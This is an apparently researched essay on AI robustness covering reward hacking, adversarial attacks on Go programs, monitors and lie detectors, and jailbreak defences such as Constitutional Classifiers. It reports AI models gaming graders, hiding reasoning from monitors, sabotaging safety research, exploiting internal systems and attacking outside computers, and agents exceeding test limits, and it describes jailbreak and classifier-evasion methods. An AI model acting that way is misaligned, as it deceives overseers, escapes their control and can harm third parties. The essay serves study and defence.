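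Suppose, with invented numbers, that the file agent writes summaries of contracts, and a reward model correctly scores all but one in a thousand of them between 0 and 10. The remaining one is worthless but contains a stock phrase that earns it a 20. The average error is only 0.02 points. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 10 summaries will end up with a worthless one about 1% of the time, and this rises to about 99% if the developer chooses from 5,000.

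*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that one reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The model it was training exploited this so persistently that training collapsed. Ordinary tests may not reveal such flaws. According to *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs.

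*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. The training process can be the attacker, even though it has no goals and no understanding of the judge, because it searches for inputs that one particular judge gets wrong. A judge that fails on these inputs lacks adversarial robustness.

### The vulnerable-helper argument

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) generalizes this to most plans for aligning advanced AI, which it says use helper models to train or check a main model. If the main model earns a reward for a good verdict from the helper, training also rewards it for finding inputs that the helper misjudges. The main model then learns to satisfy a faulty judge, so the helper's weakness becomes an alignment problem.

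FAR.AI rated the risk for five kinds of plan:

| Plan | Main model's ability to exploit the helper | Main model's incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
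| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In scalable oversight, AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone, for example by debating each other. Iterated distillation and amplification starts with a model that imitates people, lets it consult copies of itself, and trains a new model to imitate the result.

The ratings are informal judgements. Imitation learning does well because it rewards the main model only for matching examples, though this also limits the model to roughly human performance. Auditing tools are fairly safe if their verdicts don't affect training. But if developers change the training and try again whenever a model fails an audit, they start to select for models that pass the audit, whether or not those models are safe.

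FAR.AI gave a 20% probability that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, 45% that they would solve it afterwards and 35% that they never would. The bar for "solved" was low, because attackers could still cause limited losses as long as they could not in practice cause a catastrophe.

Because years of research had brought only modest progress, FAR.AI preferred *fault-tolerant* methods, which still work when helpers are vulnerable. For instance, developers could keep auditing tools separate from the main model or use several independent checks of different kinds. They could also start from a model that imitates people and limit how hard they optimise it afterwards.

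### The attack on KataGo

FAR.AI argued against relying on more capable judges to be harder to fool, and its main evidence came from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights.

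Their first adversary tricked KataGo into ending games too early, but this worked only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all. The team blocked the trick with a fixed rule and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

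The second adversary was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won over 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a high-end home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary lost to amateurs, so it had found a weakness in KataGo without becoming good at Go. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

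KataGo's developers then started 0.08% of its practice games from positions partway through such an attack. The original adversary soon lost nearly every game against the new version. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on attack positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a vision transformer, which is a different kind of neural network. They then tested each defended Go program against adversaries trained to beat it.

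| Defence | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder but didn't prevent them. The adversary with the 81% win rate used less than 5% of its victim's training compute, but it won only 4% of games when the victim examined 4,096 positions per move. KataGo needs to examine only about 64 positions per move to play at a superhuman level. Defending against a known attack took little compute, and over the nine rounds the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defences.

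These programs play a single game and don't judge anyone's work, so they provide only indirect evidence about reward models. Go should have been a favourable case for robustness, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and the program trains against an opponent. But training only against copies of itself may have left KataGo with unusual blind spots. Each attack in the table also had a fixed target, whereas developers can update a reward model as training continues.

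### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, argued that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback does not need a robust reward model. When the main model learns to exploit a flaw in the reward model, people see some of the resulting bad answers and give them low ratings. Training the reward model on those ratings corrects the flaw. The reward model will always have other flaws, but it only has to be roughly right about the answers the main model currently produces. Each new batch of ratings makes it safe to optimise the main model a little further.

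Developers can also limit how much the main model changes between batches. Wolf and colleagues give the usual way to do this, which replaces the score R with

$$R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

Here π₀ and π are the probabilities of answer y before and after training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes an answer 1,000 times more likely, the penalty is 6.9β.

Greenblatt argued that in low-stakes settings, an easily fooled reward model has poor *sample efficiency*, meaning it takes more human ratings to get the same result. He expected larger models to need fewer ratings, and companies to have commercial reasons to reduce the number further. If there weren't enough ratings, he expected the product to be somewhat worse but not dangerous. He agreed that the people giving the ratings must not be fooled themselves.

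The nine rounds of Go training provide some evidence for both sides. With a modest amount of search, each defended version usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones, as we would expect from Greenblatt's argument. The next adversary then usually learned to beat the new version. The equivalent of that in reinforcement learning from human feedback is a period in which the judge rewards the wrong behaviour, so it matters how long that period lasts and what the main model learns from it.

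### Gleave's answers

Gleave, who co-wrote the FAR.AI article, agreed that in the simplest case the problem is mostly sample efficiency. At worst, he wrote, the main model would move from one exploit to another, which would be useless but probably not very dangerous. He still thought the number of ratings needed could be enormous. It might grow linearly if the reward model learned broad lessons from each correction, but exponentially if the model needed a separate correction for most exploits. Explicit adversarial training had left models vulnerable, and he saw no reason why the implicit kind in human feedback should work better.

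Speed would matter most when developers wanted a model to do much better than people. Gleave thought that human feedback had so far mostly brought out abilities the model already had, and that teaching new ones would take so many more training steps that people couldn't supply fresh ratings fast enough. Greenblatt was less sure that new abilities would be necessary, because a model may already have to be smarter than people to imitate them well enough.

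Gleave also worried that rewarding bad behaviour even once might strengthen some part of the model that works against its developers' interests. When developers later penalised the behaviour, training might remove that part or only make it better at fooling the judge.

To avoid this, Gleave suggested going back to the last saved version of the main model after each round, correcting the reward model and training again. Developers would move on only once people approved of the results, so the version they kept would never have earned a reward for an exploit. Greenblatt asked what safety this would add, since he saw no reason why a few rewards for odd exploits would affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. Gleave later wrote that the worry about rewarded exploits was not central to his view, and that he would be concerned even if developers restarted the main model every time they updated the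 reward model.

They disagreed more fundamentally about scalable oversight. Greenblatt thought a similar argument would apply to it, but Gleave pointed out that people cannot correct a judge's verdict on work they cannot assess. One possible solution is a judge that outputs "I don't know" when given a crafted input, so that the oversight procedure can handle that input separately. Gleave thought this might be easier than making the judge fully robust, though detecting crafted inputs is also far from solved.

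Greenblatt is right only if people recognise bad outputs, their corrections arrive before an exploit does lasting harm, and learning to exploit a judge doesn't make a model more dangerous in other situations. If any of these conditions fails in a setting that matters, Gleave is right.

### Can human feedback keep up?

Wolf and colleagues came closest to testing this. In each of four rounds, they collected ratings of the main model's latest answers, trained a new reward model on those ratings, and then trained the main model against it. A model with 7 billion parameters provided the ratings in place of humans, while the reward models had only 70 million or 160 million parameters.

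In the first round, the main model's true score fell below zero once the model had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive at similar distances, and the reward model's scores were closer to the true ones. This supports Greenblatt's account of how feedback corrects a judge, especially since β was only 0.0001, so the penalty gave little protection. But the improvements levelled off after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

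The most reliable method was to restart the main model from its original version in every round, much as Gleave had proposed. When the team continued from the latest version, the main model failed to recover after exploiting the reward model in the second round. Its answers had become less varied, which may explain the failure without assuming that a hidden part of the model worked against the developers. The experiment cannot test whether exploits would fool people, because the simulated rater's preferences counted as correct by definition.

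OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a flawed reward in commercial models. OpenAI designed the reward to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, but in 76% of the datasets the company examined, the reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. The habit also spread to answers given without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward did not apply.

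The goblins were harmless, and people noticed them, as Greenblatt would expect. But OpenAI was slow to correct the problem. It first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025 and connected it to the Nerdy personality only after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the root cause. People might have taken longer to notice a less conspicuous habit.

Some judges score each step of a model's reasoning. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that models trained with such judges could get nearly perfect scores while the accuracy of their answers stagnated. Developers can catch this if they know the correct answers, but many tasks have no answer key.

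*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when a model can choose from a large enough set of behaviours, which also suggests that developers cannot eliminate it altogether. But a judge counts as exploitable if it ranks even one pair of behaviours the wrong way round, so developers can't tell from the proof how much harm to expect.

### Does the habit spread?

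Newer evidence casts more doubt on Greenblatt's assumption that learning to exploit a judge has little effect elsewhere. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was trying to do what its developers wanted or what would be rewarded by the *grader*, the automated process that scores its work. The model's behaviour alone would not show which, because both aims usually lead to the same actions.

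The team fine-tuned two copies of each version of o3 on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing a coding task. With a late version, the first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. With an early version, the rates were much closer, at 40% and 24%.

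They also measured versions of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. Behaviour shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points in these versions, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. These models seem to have learned something more general than an odd habit such as mentioning goblins. But the results do not show how often released models would side with a grader after safety training, and the trend in o3 was stronger on some tasks than others.

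Exploitation can also spread between tasks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that a model trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, although nothing had directly rewarded sycophancy. An auditor trained to recognise exploitation in one area also helped to suppress it in others, which suggests that defences may need less training data.

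*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes earlier work at Anthropic in which models that learned to exploit rewards became much more likely to deceive and to sabotage safety research. Human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting worked better, though it also had gaps.

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 is the clearest evidence that exploitation during training can do harm. Rogero reports that the company's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months while training continued. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July. It fixed the flaws and resumed training, but the models later attacked other organisations' computers, apparently to cheat on tests. The main weakness was in the software around the models, so a reward model that resisted crafted inputs might not have prevented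 the incident. But the incident weakens the assumption that people will notice exploitation before it does harm.

### Training against a detector

If developers train a model to satisfy a lie detector or a monitor, that detector or monitor comes under the same pressure as a reward model. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that such training can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector. On familiar data, the detector caught 99.8% of lies when allowed to wrongly flag a quarter of honest answers, but only 35% when allowed no false alarms. It also relied partly on how answers were worded, so a high score on familiar data did not make it robust.

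Monitors that read a model's written reasoning have a similar problem. Rogero reports that they can help detect cheating, but using their verdicts in training can lead models to hide their reasoning and keep cheating. A detector is therefore more trustworthy for evaluation if developers have not trained the model against it. Developers still have to act on what the detector finds, though, and repeatedly retraining a model until it passes brings back some of the pressure to evade detection. Saving a different detector for the final check would help, provided the two don't share the same weaknesses.

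### A robust judge and a well-behaved model

A judge that could not be fooled would still not guarantee a well-behaved model. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model whose goal is the judge's approval and a model that shares its developers' goals behave identically whenever the judge rewards the intended behaviour. A perfect judge would give both full marks. It would also give full marks to the file agent on any night when the audit log was running.

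Conversely, a model can behave well even if its judge is easy to fool. A file agent trained to imitate careful clerks might never produce an input that exploits the judge's weakness, because its training never rewarded it for finding one.

A robust judge could directly improve worst-case reliability if it also checked the model's actions during deployment. Greenblatt noted that a reward model that never gave a decent score to a very bad output could prevent catastrophes by filtering outputs before they took effect. This would work only if the main model could not collude with the filter or take control of it. Because the stakes would be high, developers could not rely on correcting the judge after it made a mistake.

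A researcher on Redwood's injury project considers this use of judges one of the main ways that adversarial robustness could reduce catastrophic risk. He agrees with Greenblatt that it matters little in low-stakes settings. But weaker, trusted models may have to check the actions of a stronger model that has a reason to fool them. The stronger model may get few attempts, since developers can respond if they notice one. A trusted model acting as a filter could stop the file agent from deleting the archive even while the audit log was down, as long as the filter was still running and recognised what the agent was about to delete.

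## Does resisting crafted inputs prevent catastrophic misuse by people?

When people can use a model only through a company's service, resistance to crafted inputs makes misuse slower and more expensive, which gives other safeguards time to work. It has not made any leading model impossible to misuse, and it offers little protection once anyone can download a model.

If a model could help someone build a weapon, its refusals have to hold against people who work hard to defeat them. This is adversarial robustness in its original sense, with a person as the attacker and a jailbreak as the crafted input. A successful jailbreak could lead to disaster even if the model has no goals of its own.

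### O'Gara's argument

In December 2023 the AI safety researcher Aidan O'Gara argued that misuse was reason enough to work on robustness, apart from any benefit for AI systems that judge other AI systems. The argument has four premises:

1. People could use AI to cause a catastrophe. O'Gara mentioned cyberattacks and political persuasion but found biological weapons the most convincing case. Models at the time were not clearly more useful for this than textbooks, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told the US Congress that this might change in two to three years.
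2. Models did not reliably refuse. One automated attack succeeded on 47% of attempts against GPT-4 and 2% against Claude 2. Another succeeded on 43% and 61%.
3. No easy solution was likely. After a decade and thousands of papers, the best image classifiers still failed on about three in ten small photographs under a limited attack, and Redwood's injury filter had fallen well short of its target.
4. Progress was possible. Researchers had hardly studied realistic attackers, and a defence that stops most people is worth having because few people can invent a new attack.

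O'Gara also assumed that closed models, whose weights stay with the company, would be more dangerous than open ones, and that malicious people could use them.

The premise about catastrophe looks stronger now, at least for cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. The argument is weaker in moving from these premises to robustness, because a company has other ways to stop a dangerous customer.

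### Catching the user instead

Greenblatt and his colleague Buck Shlegeris made this reply in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. They assumed that an amateur would need at least hundreds of answers to build a biological weapon. A company could therefore tolerate some harmful answers if it caught the user early enough.

Under their plan, the company removes biology from its main model's training data. It offers a separate biology model only to customers who have proved their identity. Several different AI monitors check the queries, and human experts read the most suspicious ones. The company permanently bans anyone it catches seeking a weapon or attempting a jailbreak, and refers would-be bioterrorists to the police.

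The monitors can be fairly weak. If they catch each dangerous query with a probability of only 5%, and an attack takes 100 queries, the chance of catching the attacker is

$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 0.994$$

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. If ten good answers were enough, the chance of catching the attacker would fall to 40%, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that the number of queries may be a crux. The formula also assumes that each query is a separate chance to catch the attacker. Someone with a jailbreak that cut the monitors' chance of catching them to 0.1% per query could make all 100 queries with a 10% risk of discovery. The plan relies on bans to stop people from finding such a jailbreak by trial and error.

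It would also be more likely to fail against many attackers. If there were 200, each with a 99.4% chance of being caught, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one got through. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would respond by closing the service or greatly strengthening the monitoring once more than three police investigations were open.

They treat cybercrime differently because its harm comes mostly from volume. They suggest that a company might only have to keep criminal queries below about 100,000 to keep damage below $100 million. However, the company can't remove programming ability from its main model, and it may be unable to check every customer's identity.

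O'Gara replied that the plan still needs automated monitors, and that it becomes more expensive or less effective if they are easy to fool. Without automated monitors, people would have to read every query. O'Gara estimated that, at 15 seconds per query and wages of $5 an hour, this would cost about $6 a month for a typical ChatGPT subscriber paying $20. The two sides held similar views. O'Gara thought that existing models could probably catch 5% of dangerous queries but worried that attacks would improve, while Greenblatt agreed that more robust models and monitors would help considerably.

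Greenblatt and Shlegeris concede that none of this helps with open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without monitoring or an account that could be banned. For models that make biological weapons much easier to build, they suggest withholding the weights, at least until society has strong enough defences against such weapons.

### Classifiers around the model

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a defence that does not depend on the main model's own refusals. One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another checks the answer as the model writes it, predicts after each token whether the full answer will be harmful, and can cut it off.

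The "constitution" is a written list of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generates examples of both kinds, and the team translates, rephrases and disguises them to add variety before training the classifiers. Developers can cover a new danger by editing the list and training again.

Anthropic's team mainly wanted to stop *universal jailbreaks*, techniques that work on the vast majority of dangerous questions in a subject. These matter most for weapons because a complicated project has many steps. Someone with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes that protection by making an answer likely at every step.

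The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a technique that could get it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports described a technique that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One seemed to, but a software error had let text through after the classifier flagged it.

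The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. In automated tests, a later version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic. Compared with the unguarded model, it refused only 0.38 percentage points more of real traffic and cost 24% more to run.

Further attacks exposed a weakness in this design. It classified answers without the questions, so some harmful answers looked benign. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that processes both question and answer. They then reduced computation by running a lightweight check on every exchange and a more intensive one only on suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the lightweight check is a linear probe on the main model's activations, which passes about 5.5% of traffic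 to the second classifier.

Attackers had to find techniques that got the model to answer eight forbidden questions. A vulnerability counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
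| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost fell sharply, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious vulnerabilities. If attempts were independent, that same rate would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No attacker found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours, but experts working outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

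### When attackers adapt

Many published defences have faced much weaker tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 of them, including carefully worded instructions and several kinds of adversarial training. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. In the re-test, attacks adapted to each defence had success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

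A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences, but an adapted attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. An online contest with more than 500 participants produced successful attacks in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence. This fairly tests the claim that a defence is secure, but it does not measure how many real criminals would get through, especially if the company banned them after a few failed attempts.

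In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute developed an automated attack that needs access only to a system's responses. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology questions. It evaded Anthropic's latest deployed classifier 92–100% of the time, depending on the model. So a system can withstand more than a thousand hours of attacks by people and still fail against a better automated search.

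Jailbreaks complicated enough to get past a classifier often also make the model's answers to the attacker worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that one such attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%.

Zhu and colleagues found that this penalty shrinks as models improve. Across 28 jailbreaks and five sets of science questions, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. Opus lost 2% under the automated attack. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for frontier models not assume that jailbreaks will make the models much less capable. The penalty may last longer for agents, since the average loss was 40% in a preliminary test on one agentic task.

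### What the scores leave out

Leo Schwinn and colleagues criticised the field's measures in a 2025 position paper, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They argue that researchers working on image classifiers lost years to defences that scored well at first but failed proper tests, and that researchers working on language models risk repeating the mistake. They want researchers to divide the problem into smaller parts and produce results that others can measure, reproduce and compare.

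Robustness is harder to measure in language models than in image classifiers, because someone has to judge whether an answer about chemistry would really help a weapon-maker. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to award points for relevant details, and many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading more than the defence. Some earned points mainly by producing very long answers. An attack success rate can therefore overstate the danger. It can also understate it if the test uses only a fixed set of old attacks.

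Counting vulnerabilities per thousand attempts is also flawed because unskilled attackers add many attempts but few discoveries. A defence would therefore look stronger against a crowd of them than against a few experts. Measuring the time to the first success avoids that problem, but the result still depends on the attackers, as it did with Redwood's filter. Davies (2025) used this measure to report the UK AI Security Institute's results in *State of Jailbreaks*, and called it "pretty rough".

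### Do size and computation help?

The improvement Davies reported was large, although the measure was rough. The institute needed about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later, but it had still broken every model it had tested.

Davies attributed the improvement mainly to companies' targeted work on safeguards, not to more capable models. In a contest the institute helped run, models' scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but ten minutes on other harmful subjects, where its developers had presumably invested less.

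Size seems to help more when developers train the model specifically as a defence. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data, and the larger ones consistently caught more jailbreaks. More training data helped too. General ability may contribute little to robustness until a model is trained to recognise attacks.

Evidence is mixed on whether using more computation at answering time improves robustness. In the Go experiments, examining more positions per move made the programs harder to beat but did not make them secure. Among Anthropic's classifiers, the exchange classifier used 50% more computation than its predecessor and had about half the rate of serious vulnerabilities. The final version used a small fraction of the computation and its rate was at least as low, so a better design mattered more than extra computation.

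Extra thinking by the main model can also help an attacker. Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 kept more of its ability under a jailbreak when it could think at length. They did not measure whether thinking made the model more likely to refuse, so more thinking could prevent some attacks while making the successful ones more useful to the attacker.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards for general use. Its classifiers pass blocked requests to a weaker model.

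Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers are meant to block requests that mainly help attackers, such as writing ransomware, and requests that both professionals and criminals make, such as developing exploits. They are meant to allow ordinary defensive work. The fourth group falls between the blocked and allowed requests and consists of low-risk tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic considers these tasks unlikely to do harm but blocks many of them as a safety margin.

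An external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, however, had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. That April, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

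Shortly after the release, US officials learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treats the episode as a plain failure of the safeguards. Anthropic maintains that the technique reached only into the safety margin. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic also responded to another researcher's public claim, finding that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the others contained only publicly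 available information.

The two accounts of the Amazon report can both be correct. The classifiers let through something they were supposed to block, but the attackers may have been able to get the same thing elsewhere. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the second point, and CNAS described the severity as contested while access was still suspended.

A draft scale from Anthropic and its partners is meant to settle such disputes. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily they could find it. The score is zero if the attacker gains nothing new. For example, a jailbreak that uncovered a famous software flaw in 2021, before anyone knew of it, would have been serious, but one that uncovered the same flaw today would score zero.

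Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Safeguards can also be adjusted to reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut the number of biology queries sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

The company now combines classifiers with several measures like those Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposed. It restricts access to the least guarded models, monitors use after the fact and keeps records of traffic for 30 days. It hopes to make universal jailbreaks so slow and difficult that it can catch them before anyone can use them at scale, though it does not expect to prevent them all. This role for adversarial robustness is more modest and more achievable than O'Gara's ideal of a model that consistently refuses.

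### Models that anyone can download

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, harmful requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request when asked directly. Under three kinds of attack, it complied 98–100% of the time in every subject and kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

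The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of effort. The quickest used a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, unchanged. Struppek and colleagues, from FAR.AI, used DeepSeek's official service, where the company could still add a classifier. But DeepSeek cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Even if those copies refused every harmful request, their owners could retrain them to stop refusing.

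O'Gara's assumption that closed models are more dangerous therefore matters a great deal. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an overall capability rating of 800, compared with 1,260 for GPT-5.5. The gap was much smaller on difficult science questions, where DeepSeek scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. Answering exam questions is not the same as doing laboratory work, but an open model can be dangerous without being the best. Once an open model is good enough to help build a weapon, safeguards on closed models protect only against whatever extra help those models could give.

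### Bad users and bad aims

Suppose no email could get the file agent to leak the payroll folder or help a criminal. The agent might still wipe the archive when the audit log fails, because it could do that without anyone asking it to.

A model that is easy to exploit doesn't necessarily have harmful goals either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failures show that its refusals are weak, but they don't show that it has a goal of helping terrorists. A model could comply with every jailbreak and still never do anything harmful unprompted.

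Agents can also cause trouble when nobody is trying to misuse them. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes an incident in which AI agents went beyond the limits of a test at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had switched off some of the models' safeguards, given them internet access and not told them explicitly what was forbidden online, so the incident isn't good evidence that the models had bad aims. But better refusal of malicious requests would not have prevented it, because the testers made no such request.

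Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect the solutions to misuse and to misaligned models to be mostly separate. Output classifiers can help with both, but account bans help only with misuse.

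## How did mixing the three meanings affect judgements of robustness research?

Researchers who rated "robustness" were often rating different things. Similarly, five common arguments about the research each hold for one meaning of the word but not for another. There is much less evidence that the confusion changed anyone's funding or career.

### Critch's 1 out of 10

In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten research areas on how much they would help prevent AI disasters on the scale of human extinction. Out-of-distribution robustness scored 1 out of 10, the same as preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, scored 8. Critch called the scores entirely subjective.

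He used "out-of-distribution robustness" to mean coping with surroundings that change, for example between testing and deployment, which is natural distribution shift. He scored it low because, in his view, companies would mostly use any progress to put more AI into use sooner, and researchers in the area rarely thought hard enough about society to foresee their technology's effects on it. He made a partial exception for a paper by Thomas Dietterich on robust human organisations.

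Critch also scored neglect, meaning how far technical progress in each area lagged behind what was needed. This area's score fell from 5 in 2015 to 3 in 2020, and he predicted it would fall to 1 by 2030, because companies cannot sell AI products that break when conditions change.

None of this concerns attackers or models with hidden goals. But Critch gave the area 4 out of 10 for educational value, partly because of a question that goes beyond ordinary shift. If an operation was safe the first 1,000 times in a controlled setting, how can anyone know it will be safe 1,000,000 times while the setting keeps changing? A commenter found the low score puzzling because answering that question was basically the goal of the whole field. The commenter wrote that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour developers would have recognised as bad if they had seen it in training.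 Critch had scored research on changing data, while the commenter was defending something closer to worst-case reliability.

The two also disagreed about how better methods would affect deployment. Suppose a company releases the file agent as soon as its error rate on unfamiliar documents falls to 2%. Better methods might bring the release forward from September to March, but customers would get a 2% error rate either way. Critch thought companies' real decisions worked roughly like this. The commenter thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, so better methods would also make the released agent somewhat more reliable.

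Critch's objection is strongest for research on problems that a company checks for before release. Research on failures that no release test would catch has little effect on the release date, so the objection barely applies to work on strategic misbehaviour, even if Critch was right about companies.

Rohin Shah summarised the essay for a newsletter and gave companies' incentives as the main reason for the low score, although Critch had used that argument to explain neglect. Shah and Critch disagreed mainly about which risks matter most, so clearer terms would not have settled their disagreement. Shah thought they might agree about the strength of the incentives, since he put the chance of an existentially bad alignment failure at only 10% even without extra work by people worried about the long-term future. But he was much more optimistic than Critch about governance, so technical failures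 looked relatively more important to him.

### A category for storms and burglars

A year later, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) used "Robustness" as one of four headings for the whole field, covering both rare, extreme events and deliberate attacks. Their example of an extreme event was the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. They also noted that a stop sign can be tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer, in which case a car should ignore it.

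The paper discusses accidents and attacks separately, and suggests only that it "may" be possible to unify them by training systems against the worst environments an adversary can create. It puts models with secretly planted behaviour under a different heading, "Monitoring". Under rare events, the team recommended studying *competent errors*, such as a digital assistant skilfully booking a flight to the wrong city. These are harder to classify, because they resemble the CoinRun agent's wrong goal more than a strange stop sign.

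Thomas Woodside and Hendrycks returned to many of the same problems in 2022, for readers worried about existential risk. They gave adversarial robustness three dots for importance, one for neglectedness and two for tractability (how readily researchers can make progress). They gave models with planted triggers the same ratings, except for two dots for neglectedness.

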